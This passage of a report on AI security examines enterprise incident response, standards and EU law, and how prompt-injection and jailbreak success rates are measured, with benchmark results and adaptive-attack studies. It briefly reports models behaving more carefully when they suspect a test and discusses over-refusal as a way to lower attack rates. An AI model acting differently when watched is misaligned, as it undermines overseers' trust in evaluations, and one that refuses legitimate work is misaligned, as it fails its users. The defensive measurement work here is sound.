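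Defenders have to learn about new kinds of attack from other sources, such as public reports and Google's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Google also invites researchers to live events where they attack features before release. A bounty gives researchers a reason to tell the company first, but the company still has to fix the flaw. Microsoft took about eight months to patch the memory flaw that Varonis reported in December 2025.

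The manufacturer probably doesn't need a paid bounty, but it does need a published address for reports and someone who reads them. Its most useful report came from a supplier with no interest in AI security. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, which shows the value of having many people watching. It now lets trusted reporters trigger an automatic quarantine. This worked against similar malware in the telnyx package, though the quarantine still came nearly two hours after the first report.

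### Published guidance

Companies can base their response plans on published guides. CoSAI's framework is the most detailed of those discussed here, with a list of what to log and step-by-step playbooks for particular attacks. In-Q-Tel's guidebook is useful for deciding who is in charge and what to do while the cause is unknown. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response*, published by Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in January 2026, is more conceptual and covers how to extend an existing response plan to AI.

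NIST's general incident-response guidance covers the basic stages. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) sets out NIST's plan to update that guidance for attacks on AI, with separate recommendations for misuse and malfunctions. This division makes sense for writing guidance, but a response team often won't know at first which kind of incident it is dealing with.

CoSAI's sample playbooks need adapting before use. The one for prompt injection starts by scanning for known attack templates and ends if it finds none. An offer that reads like ordinary business correspondence would pass that scan, so the manufacturer should add another way to start the procedure, such as a supplier calling to complain.

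## What enterprises adopt and what standards and law require

Most companies have no incident response plan, so a response playbook is of little use to them. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Home Office, found that 25% of all businesses and 76% of large ones had a formal plan for cyber incidents of any kind. The survey didn't cover plans for AI incidents, but few companies would write one without also having a general plan, so the share with an AI plan is probably no higher than 25%.

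### How many companies check the AI they use

The British survey is the best guide to what ordinary companies do, because it covered a representative sample of 2,112 businesses of all sizes between August and December 2025. About a third of them were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices for managing AI's risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans to.

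The 24% looks worse than it is, because a third of the group hadn't yet adopted any AI tools. But even if every company with such practices already used AI, only about 35% of AI users would have them (24% × 31 ÷ 21, since 31% of all businesses were in the group and 21% had adopted AI).

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) gives much more encouraging figures. It reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all respondents, 40% said their organisations reviewed the tools periodically and 24% said only once.

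The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 qualified respondents, including senior executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, between August and 1 October 2025. These respondents mostly work for organisations that take security seriously. The British sample includes many firms with fewer than ten staff, and large British firms also do far more on security than average. For example, 69% of them weigh security heavily when they buy software, compared with 22% of all businesses.

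The rise from 37% to 64% is too large to be sampling noise, but part of it may come from a change in who answered the survey, since the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321 qualified respondents.

Neither survey shows much about resistance. The World Economic Forum reports whether organisations had a process and how often they reviewed their tools, but not what the reviews tested. A company that only sent its supplier a questionnaire could truthfully say it had a process.

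Figures on red-teaming are even harder to find. In the British survey, 13% of businesses had carried out penetration testing, in which authorised testers try to break into ordinary systems. Presumably fewer attack their own AI to test it. Asking businesses directly about red-teaming might not help much, because practitioners disagree about what it is. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner defined it as using one language model to attack another, and a second applied the term to a study of ordinary users trying to jailbreak a chatbot.

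These surveys don't count companies that use filters either. Many companies have one without having chosen it, because it came with the provider's model.

Vendors publish more specific numbers, but they have a commercial interest in them. Cisco, which sells products for securing AI agents, found that 29% of organisations felt prepared to secure them. This figure measures confidence, and a company that has thought hard about agents may well feel less prepared than one that hasn't.

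### What agent products let companies restrict

The products companies buy also show what they could be using. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Cursor and Devin.

| Control | Products that offer it |
|---|---|
| Limits on the files, networks or services an agent can reach | 16 of 21 |
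| Human approval of individual actions | 15 of 21 |
| Written rules about what the agent may do | 14 of 21 |
| Labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted | 0 of 21 |
| Automatic checks of each action against the user's request | 0 of 21 |

These numbers cover what vendors ship and don't measure what customers switch on. The figure of 14 also overstates the protection, because many products keep the written rules in a file that the model reads. Those rules work only if the model follows them, which Wang and colleagues compare to asking the agent to promise to behave. A deceived model may not follow them.

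The last zero is debatable because Claude Code's auto mode has a classifier that decides whether the user authorised a risky action, which seems very similar to checking the action against the user's request. The zero for data labels is also slightly out of date, since Microsoft announced its experimental FIDES labels in May.

The fact that many vendors independently chose to rely on human decisions doesn't show that these are a more reliable basis for security than automated ones, though Wang and colleagues treat it as evidence that they are. Vendors would have reason to ship an approval button even if it worked badly, because it is cheap to build and leaves the user partly to blame when something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues themselves describe users turning into "OK-button machines".

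Companies seem to limit how much their agents do without human intervention. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. According to a summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents ran for at most 10 steps before a person had to intervene. The developers were mainly worried about reliability, but the limit also reduces how many steps an agent can take on an injected instruction before a person intervenes. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the share is probably lower now.

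### What practitioners have told researchers since 2020

In the first well-known study of practice, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), Microsoft researchers interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them large and most in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. The paper's table shows that 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer did not secure their machine-learning systems, although its introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

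Some of the reasons were misunderstandings. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries had built-in protection against these attacks. One respondent bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to handle this protection. Another called the attacks "futuristic" compared with phishing and ordinary malware.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 17.3% had seen somebody get around an AI system. When asked for details, only five people (3.6%) described an attack on a model, and two of those doubted that it was deliberate. In one of the clearer cases, workers who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they felt threatened by automation.

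Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. One had tested a model against adversarial attacks before release, and none monitored a model for them. One practitioner wrongly believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to attempt evasion, even though clients could query its models over the internet. The researchers recruited through a freelancing platform, and freelancers may not know everything a client's security team does, so the study probably somewhat understates how much companies do to defend their models.

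All three samples are small and non-random, and they predate the agents that companies now deploy. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners' modest concern may have been reasonable, because outsiders seldom had much access to their models. That argument is fair for a company that forecasts sales from its own records, but it doesn't apply to the manufacturer's accounts assistant, which anybody can reach by email.

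Attitudes have certainly changed. In the 2026 World Economic Forum survey, 87% of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025.

### Why access limits spread and adversarial training doesn't

The biggest obstacle to adversarial training is that most companies don't train the models they use. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, 70% of the agents in Pan's study relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model without changing its weights. Even in 2020, only 2 of the 28 organisations in Microsoft's study built their systems from scratch.

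A bank that trains its own fraud detector can use adversarial training or certified defences, but both require more computing and make the detector less accurate. The bank will see the lost accuracy every day in false alarms and customer complaints, while the attacks that these defences prevented won't appear in any report.

Skills also affect which defences enterprises adopt. The practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed had mostly learned about adversarial attacks from podcasts, blogs and research papers, and found the papers hard to apply. They also lacked production-ready defences. Responsibility was unclear because model builders rarely spoke to security staff.

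IT departments, by contrast, already restrict access. In the British survey, 73% of businesses (96% of large ones) restricted administrator rights to specific users, and 48% (91% of large ones) had some form of security monitoring. Extending these controls to an agent takes work, but it doesn't require learning a new field. Buying a filter is easier still. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents' weaknesses now exceed the expertise of typical developers, and that researchers should supply ready-made tools, such as hardened sandboxes, that a developer can add with a simple call.

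Companies may also wait until they are attacked before adding defences. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations with more experience of attacks had more protective measures, as did those that expected attacks and those that had used AI for longer. Company size made no significant difference. However, having more protective measures could also lead companies to report more attacks, since a company with good monitoring notices more of them.

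*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) defends companies that skip robust training, arguing that many adversarial attacks are unlikely to hit an average organisation and that measures outside the model often deal with them better, without losing accuracy. The likelihood estimate is out of date for agents, which constantly take in text from strangers, but the preference for changing the system around the model has held up much better and is close to current official advice on containment.

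### Voluntary frameworks

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of web security flaws, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and calls for layered controls. OWASP has a separate list for agents. Both lists are good for teaching developers what can go wrong, but they don't set requirements that a company can be tested against. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard does. Testers can check its requirements one by one, and the requirements are grouped into three levels so that riskier systems have to meet more of them.

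MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for something like it in 2020, because security teams already used MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. ATLAS sets no requirements for companies, but it helps them decide what a red team should try and describe incidents in terms that other companies will recognise.

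NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies choose to. It includes controls for limiting access, logging, penetration testing, and rehearsing incident and recovery plans. In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" that select and adapt the controls relevant to particular uses of AI, including assistants based on language models, predictive models, single agents and groups of agents. With these overlays, companies that already follow the catalogue can add AI to an existing audit.

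The European standards body ETSI has turned a British code of practice into EN 304 223, a standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It divides duties between the developer of a system and the company that operates it, which helps with the split responsibility described at the start. Developers must test a system's security before release, and operators must test it again before deployment. Both must write, test and maintain plans for handling incidents and recovering from them. The standard sets no pass mark, so an operator could comply by running a test that is far too easy.

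### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job.

The article treats robustness and cybersecurity as separate duties. Robustness concerns unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. If a bank's credit model receives an applicant's income in the wrong currency, its response is a matter of robustness. The article suggests backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

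Cybersecurity concerns outsiders who exploit a weakness to change how the system behaves, for example an applicant who keeps adjusting a false application until the model accepts it. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Preventing an attack is resistance, and most of the other verbs describe resilience, so the law requires both. Confusingly, it uses "resilient" for both faults and attacks. Prompt injection isn't named, but it fits the law's description of inputs designed to make a model err.

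The text contains no success rate, recovery time or test procedure. European standards bodies are writing standards to fill that gap, and a provider that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act (Data Protection Report, 2026). Because the standards were late, the EU postponed the duties. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, it moves the deadline for standalone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline is now 2 August 2028.

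Even then, the evidence may consist largely of the provider's own paperwork. For most standalone uses, the provider assesses itself and keeps a technical file. The Act requires that file to include signed test reports and the metrics used for accuracy and robustness. Under a separate item on cybersecurity, the file must state only which measures are in place.

Article 15 binds the provider of the high-risk system, meaning whoever develops it and puts it into service under their own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is a provider. If the bank buys the model instead, its duties are lighter and include following the supplier's instructions, monitoring the system and keeping its logs for at least six months.

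A different article, in force since August 2025, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. That testing concerns large-scale dangers to society and need not cover whether text planted in an invoice can redirect a payment.

### Rules for banks

The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring but expressly excludes fraud detection. Article 15 therefore does not apply to a bank's fraud detector, even though few models face more determined attackers.

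The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers their information systems in general, including AI. All but the smallest firms must test the systems behind critical functions, as well as their continuity and recovery plans, at least once a year. Supervisors select the more important firms for a much tougher test, normally every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. In December 2025, Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, published non-binding guidance on how to apply these rules to AI. New York's Department of Financial Services had told firms in October 2024 that its existing cybersecurity regulation covered risks from AI.

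British regulators require a bank to name its important business services, such as payments, and decide how much disruption to each would be intolerable. The bank must be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The limit resembles the required minimum in the Cloud Security Alliance's definition of resilience, except that a supervisor can challenge one that is too generous. If the payment service depends on a fraud detector, the bank has to plan for losing the detector.

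These rules require much better evidence of resilience than the AI Act does, but they give firms a lot of freedom to choose what to rehearse. A bank could successfully rehearse recovering from a data centre fire without ever considering a poisoned fraud-detection model whose backup is also poisoned.

The frameworks and laws compare roughly like this:

| Framework or law | Evidence of resistance | Evidence of resilience | Binding? |
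|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP top-ten lists | None | None | No |
| OWASP verification standard | Checks against each requirement | Some, such as checks on monitoring | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | None, though it supplies attacks to try | None | No |
| NIST control catalogue and overlays | Penetration tests, if selected | Rehearsed response and recovery plans, if selected | The catalogue binds federal agencies |
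| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security tests before release and deployment | Tested incident and recovery plans | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Mostly documents, with no set threshold | Mostly documents | From December 2027 |
| DORA | Yearly tests, simulated attacks on selected firms | Yearly tests of continuity and recovery plans | Yes, for EU financial firms |

The manufacturer's accounts assistant and procurement agent aren't on any high-risk list, and the rules for banks don't apply to it. If it wants evidence about the products it buys, it has to ask for it in its contracts. Few companies make even ordinary security checks on their suppliers. In the British survey, 15% of businesses had reviewed the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers, and 11% required suppliers to hold any certificate.

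## Measuring resistance by counting successful attacks

Vendors and researchers usually express a model's resistance as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks

The tester decides what counts as an attempt and as a success. Those decisions can change the attack success rate more than switching to a different model would, so the rate means very little unless the reader knows what they were.

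### What counts as an attempt

In Gray Swan's public competition, participants could try an injection and see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which is a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. The paper uses the rate per attempt. But an attacker who can test injections on their own copy of an assistant only has to send a company the ones that worked, so the company may see a success rate closer to 12.8%.

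An attempt can also involve many messages. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used automated attackers to try to jailbreak three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. In one kind of attack, each attempt was a search in which an attacking model wrote many versions of a request and developed the promising ones. These searches succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.5% of cases, while simple disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded in 0.17%. Franco ran so many of the disguises that pooling every attempt on Opus 4.8 would give a rate of 2.0%. Franco sensibly reports each kind of attack separately, but a vendor that pooled them could make its model look more resistant by adding thousands of attacks that rarely work.

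Choosing strong attacks raises the measured success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 gave way to 0.5% of attempts in the competition, but to 2.5% when Dziemian's team reran 2,679 attacks that had each already succeeded against at least one model.

Among predictive models, RobustBench's leading image classifier is wrong on about 26% of attacked images and about 6% of ordinary ones. Attacks cause errors on about 21% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly, which is a better measure of the attacker's success than the 26%.

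### What counts as a success

The rates from the competition would be much higher if they included harmful actions that the agent didn't hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met the conditions in only 24% of such cases, so with a published rate of 0.5%, it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Without the concealment rule, the worst model's rate would have been about eight times the best model's, instead of 17 times.

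The manufacturer loses money when its assistant pays a thief, whether or not the assistant mentions the payment, but staff have a better chance of cancelling a payment they know about. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) accounts for this by reporting hidden successes as a separate rate. It found that an attack's chance of staying hidden depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards.

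### What counts as a scenario

A scenario is a combination of a user's task, a place where the attacker can plant text, and a harmful goal. In the desktop test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. That is about 15 successes, all in the same scenario, so the rate would have been zero without that scenario.

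In the coding test, attackers succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. The share of attempts helps estimate how likely a single malicious file is to succeed, while the share of scenarios is more useful if the same attacker can keep trying.

### Rules, models and people as judges

The cheapest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to have software apply a rule, such as checking whether the agent called the payment tool with the attacker's account number. A rule gives the same result every time, but it detects only outcomes the tester anticipated. The payment rule would miss an assistant that paid nobody but gave the buyer a false summary.

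Judging text usually requires a language model. The competition used rules in 39 of its 41 scenarios and a model in 34, so most used both. The model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on each condition, such as concealment. An attack succeeded only if every score was above 7.

Testers can choose whether a model judge is more likely to miss successful attacks or to report false ones. For an earlier browser test, Anthropic used a judge that caught nearly every successful attack but sometimes counted a failed one as a success, so the published success rate was more likely to be too high than too low. People can read answers for meaning, but hundreds of thousands are too many to read, so researchers mostly have people check a sample of the model's judgments.

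In Franco's study, the number of successful attacks depended heavily on how they were judged. A single model flagged 6,840 apparent successes while the attacks ran. Five judge models from different vendors then reviewed them, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful. That left 3,217 successes, or 47% of those flagged. An earlier version of the study used three judges, but one of them confirmed at least 99% of the apparent successes it reviewed, so its vote added almost no information.

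Because Franco kept every vote, the results can be worked out for stricter and looser rules. These are the success rates for the two kinds of attack that all three models faced:

| Votes needed | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

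Fable 5 ranks best under every rule, so that result seems reliable. Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 is worse depends on the rule. The strictest judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed 20% of the flagged answers, while the other four confirmed 58% to 67%. A unanimous verdict therefore depends largely on Gemini.

The panel never reviewed successes that the original model missed, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a different attacking model, which may explain part of Fable 5.1's high rate.

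Franco also read a small sample of the confirmed answers. About a fifth of confirmed answers began with a refusal or a warning, but most of these then supplied the harmful content anyway. A judge that read only the opening lines would have mistaken those for refusals. Scoring guides can also be wrong. When some of Fable 5.2's scores for handling harmful requests slipped, thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, suspected that the guide was often marking correct responses as failures. Even a suspicion like this is a good reason for a company to read some of the failures before acting on a score.

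### The chance of success within several attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an older Gray Swan benchmark that show how inaccurate it can be to assume attempts are independent. Attackers got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

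The likeliest explanation is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose attackers can never succeed in 37% of scenarios, and in the other 63% each attempt works 7.5% of the time. The average for one attempt is still 4.7%, but no number of attempts can push the total above 63%. This invented split fits the measurements remarkably well:

| Attempts | Predicted if all scenarios are alike | Predicted by the invented split | Measured |
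|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

Real scenarios presumably vary more gradually, and an attacker with a thousand attempts might well succeed in some of the 37%. Attempts with similar wording also tend to fail together, which has the same effect on the totals.

In general, testers should work out the chance for each scenario and then average:

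success within k attempts = average over scenarios of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Here pᵢ is the success rate of one attempt in scenario i. When pᵢ varies between scenarios and k is more than 1, the result is always lower than the figure calculated from the average p. This lower figure offers a company little reassurance, because attackers reuse what works. If the manufacturer's assistant handles most invoices safely but fails in one attempt out of ten on one format, its real exposure is closer to 10% than to the average.

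### Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark

Claude models did so well on the older benchmark that their scores no longer showed which was more resistant. Anthropic now reports results on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with other developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Participants in a competition attacked leading models in 28 scenarios covering coding, tools and the computer desktop. They tried to cause harm that a user can't undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that tended to work on more than one model. It now runs these attacks on new models and calculates an attacker's chance of success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

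In July 2026, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5.

Gray Swan has since enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic published results from it with Claude Fable 5.1. The table gives the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts.

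| Model | 28 scenarios | 37 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

Most of the other companies' models scored between 24% and 53% on the larger version of the test. Opus 5's rate more than doubled from the earlier version to the larger one. Anthropic had also begun testing with its standard blocking filters switched on, but the new scenarios and attacks probably account for most of the rise. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with Opus 5's 2.0% on the earlier version would therefore badly understate the improvement.

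Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded on a single attempt 0.1% of the time, based on five successes in 7,124 runs. With so few successes, the true rate for these attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%. Nearly all the remaining weakness was in desktop use, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tools. The accounts assistant works through tools, so the overall figure may be too high for it.

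Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Models targeted in the competitions do worse because participants tailored attacks to them, and Anthropic now leaves those models out. Anthropic tested its own models without their special defences against injection, but tested rival models as their makers offer them to the public, possibly with such defences. Those defences would favour the rivals, so this difference can't explain Claude's lead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that its own test may make models from other companies look stronger than they are, because it used Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, which was trained against Claude models.

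Google's rates for its two Gemini 4 models, both below 1%, are in the same range as Claude's. But before ranking the models, a buyer would need to know that Google and Anthropic used the same version of the benchmark, the same number of attempts and similar safeguards.

A count of successful attacks can also overstate a model's resistance if the model is more careful when it suspects a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

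All of these attacks were written before they were tried on the model under test. Attackers who can revise their attacks against the finished system are likely to succeed more often.

### What zero successes prove

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. A headline in The Decoder then suggested that the model may have solved browser-based prompt injection.

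If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 129 trials, this is 2.3%. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

| Trials with no success | Highest true rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
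| 129 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The attackers made ten attempts in each of the 129 scenarios, but it is safer to calculate the limit from the number of scenarios than from the 1,290 attempts. Attempts at the same scenario are not independent, since a scenario that is hard to attack once is probably hard to attack again. Counting every attempt as independent would lower the limit to about 0.23%.

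The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, which can be risky. In Anthropic's desktop test, attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking on, even with 200 attempts at each scenario. For the next version, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Opus 4.6 may have been weaker, but Anthropic had also said that it would develop stronger attacks because the old ones no longer worked. A score of zero can therefore mean that the model is highly resistant or that the test has become too easy.

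*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) concludes from the benchmark results that developers are getting much better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases, but maintains that preventing it in general is impossible. The results clearly support the claim about specific cases, but no attack success rate could settle whether general prevention is possible.

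### MLCommons' Resilience Gap

A model that gives harmful answers even when nobody attacks it has a different problem from one that does so only under attack. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) separate the two by testing a model twice:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers normally − share of safe answers under attack

The normal test uses plain requests on hazardous subjects. The attack test puts the same kind of request into well-known jailbreaks, and the same judges score the answers in both tests. If a model answers safely 95% of the time in the normal test and 75% in the attack test, the gap is 20 percentage points. MLCommons tested 39 models, and all of them did worse under attack.

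This result is weak evidence about the strongest commercial products, because the draft benchmark covered only models with downloadable weights and didn't name them. It also used public jailbreaks, which developers can train their models to resist.

The gap can mislead on its own. A model that falls from 99% to 90% has a gap of 9 points, while one that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of only 5, even though it is much less safe in both conditions. A model that refused every request would have no gap. A company should therefore ask for both scores as well as the gap.

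### Wrongful refusals and unfinished tasks

Refusing more requests is an easy way to lower an attack success rate. In Franco's study, Fable 5 answered only 56% of the hostile prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. The search attacks succeeded 5.0% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8, but among the prompts each model answered, the rates were 9.7% and 10.1%. Most of Fable 5's advantage in those attacks therefore came from answering less often. Fable 5 kept a large lead against attacks that made a persuasive case for the request.

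All of Franco's requests were harmful, so answering less often was good. But a test with only harmful requests can't measure whether a model also turns away honest users. Anthropic tested models on 61 malicious coding requests and 61 legitimate ones, many of them about sensitive security work. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests, compared with 89.0% for Opus 5, but helped with 91.6% of the legitimate ones, compared with 99.8%. The size of this trade-off depends on the test. After Anthropic updated its test, Sonnet 5 refused about 7 points more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 and helped with 3 points fewer of the legitimate ones.

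For an agent, the tester also has to check whether it finished its task. An agent might ignore an instruction planted in an invoice but then fail to process the invoice. *AgentCanary* (2026) scores task completion alongside safety, and leaves out the task score when a test doesn't give the agent enough realistic information to complete the task.

Suppose a stricter system prompt cuts the attack success rate on the manufacturer's invoices from 1% to 0.5% but wrongly holds an extra 1% of legitimate ones. With 1,000 invoices a day, staff have to check ten more each day. If ten attacks also arrive each day, the new prompt prevents one successful attack every 20 days, and staff make 200 extra checks in that time. At two minutes each, those checks take less than seven hours, which is easily worth it if an incident costs $20,000. With one attack a month, the new prompt would take more than 16 years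 to prevent one successful attack, and the extra checks would not be worth it.

### Why the company has to test its own application

Fable 5.1 had the best score on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in Anthropic's separate coding test, attacks on the product succeeded 9.26% of the time. The coding scenarios often set off Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier, which passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. As a result, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases it answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A customer who read only the benchmark score would have overestimated the product's resistance to attacks in coding, because the classifier, though a safeguard, made those attacks more likely to succeed.

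A company's own settings can matter just as much. Without changing the model itself, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 extra instructions in the system prompt and a reminder to check each file for malicious content. Refusals of malicious coding requests then rose from 77.8% to 97.4%, and help with legitimate requests rose from 93.1% to 96.5%.

Tests can also be set up wrongly. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic reports had thinking switched on, because a default setting had changed. A company should save the exact settings of each run so it can find such mistakes.

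After choosing a model, the manufacturer should therefore also test the finished assistant, including its filters and payment rules, on a copy of its systems where no money can move. It could take 300 old invoices in many formats, plant a different attack in a copy of each, and run the clean and altered versions several times. For each invoice, it should record whether the model followed the planted instruction, whether a payment would have gone out, and whether the assistant finished the legitimate work. If no fraudulent payment gets through on any of the 300, the true rate for similar invoices could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 different invoices, because running the same 300 ten times doesn't show how the assistant handles new ones.

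## Testing resistance against attackers who adapt

If the manufacturer plants attacks in 300 old invoices, it is running a static test, in which the list of attacks is fixed before the test begins. A real thief whose invoice fails can rewrite it and send another. In an adaptive attack, the tester designs the attack against the particular defence and revises it after each failure, as a thief would.

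### Why static tests mislead

Developers can train a defence on a published list of attacks, or on similar ones. The detector PIGuard did very well on a benchmark that supplied some of its training data but very badly on an unfamiliar one. Providers may also train their models to resist well-known attacks. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no added defence, so a filter that did nothing would appear to stop nearly every attack on that model.

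The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the difference in January 2025, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. The model is long out of date, but holding back tasks is still a good way to check that an attack works beyond the tasks used to develop it.

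### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best-known study of this problem is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025 and later at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences from four families:

- Prompting defences change the text around the input. They included spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) and RPO (which adds automatically optimised wording to prevent jailbreaks).
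- Training defences change the model. They included StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks.
- Filters included Prompt Guard, PIGuard, a detector from Protect AI and Google's Model Armor.
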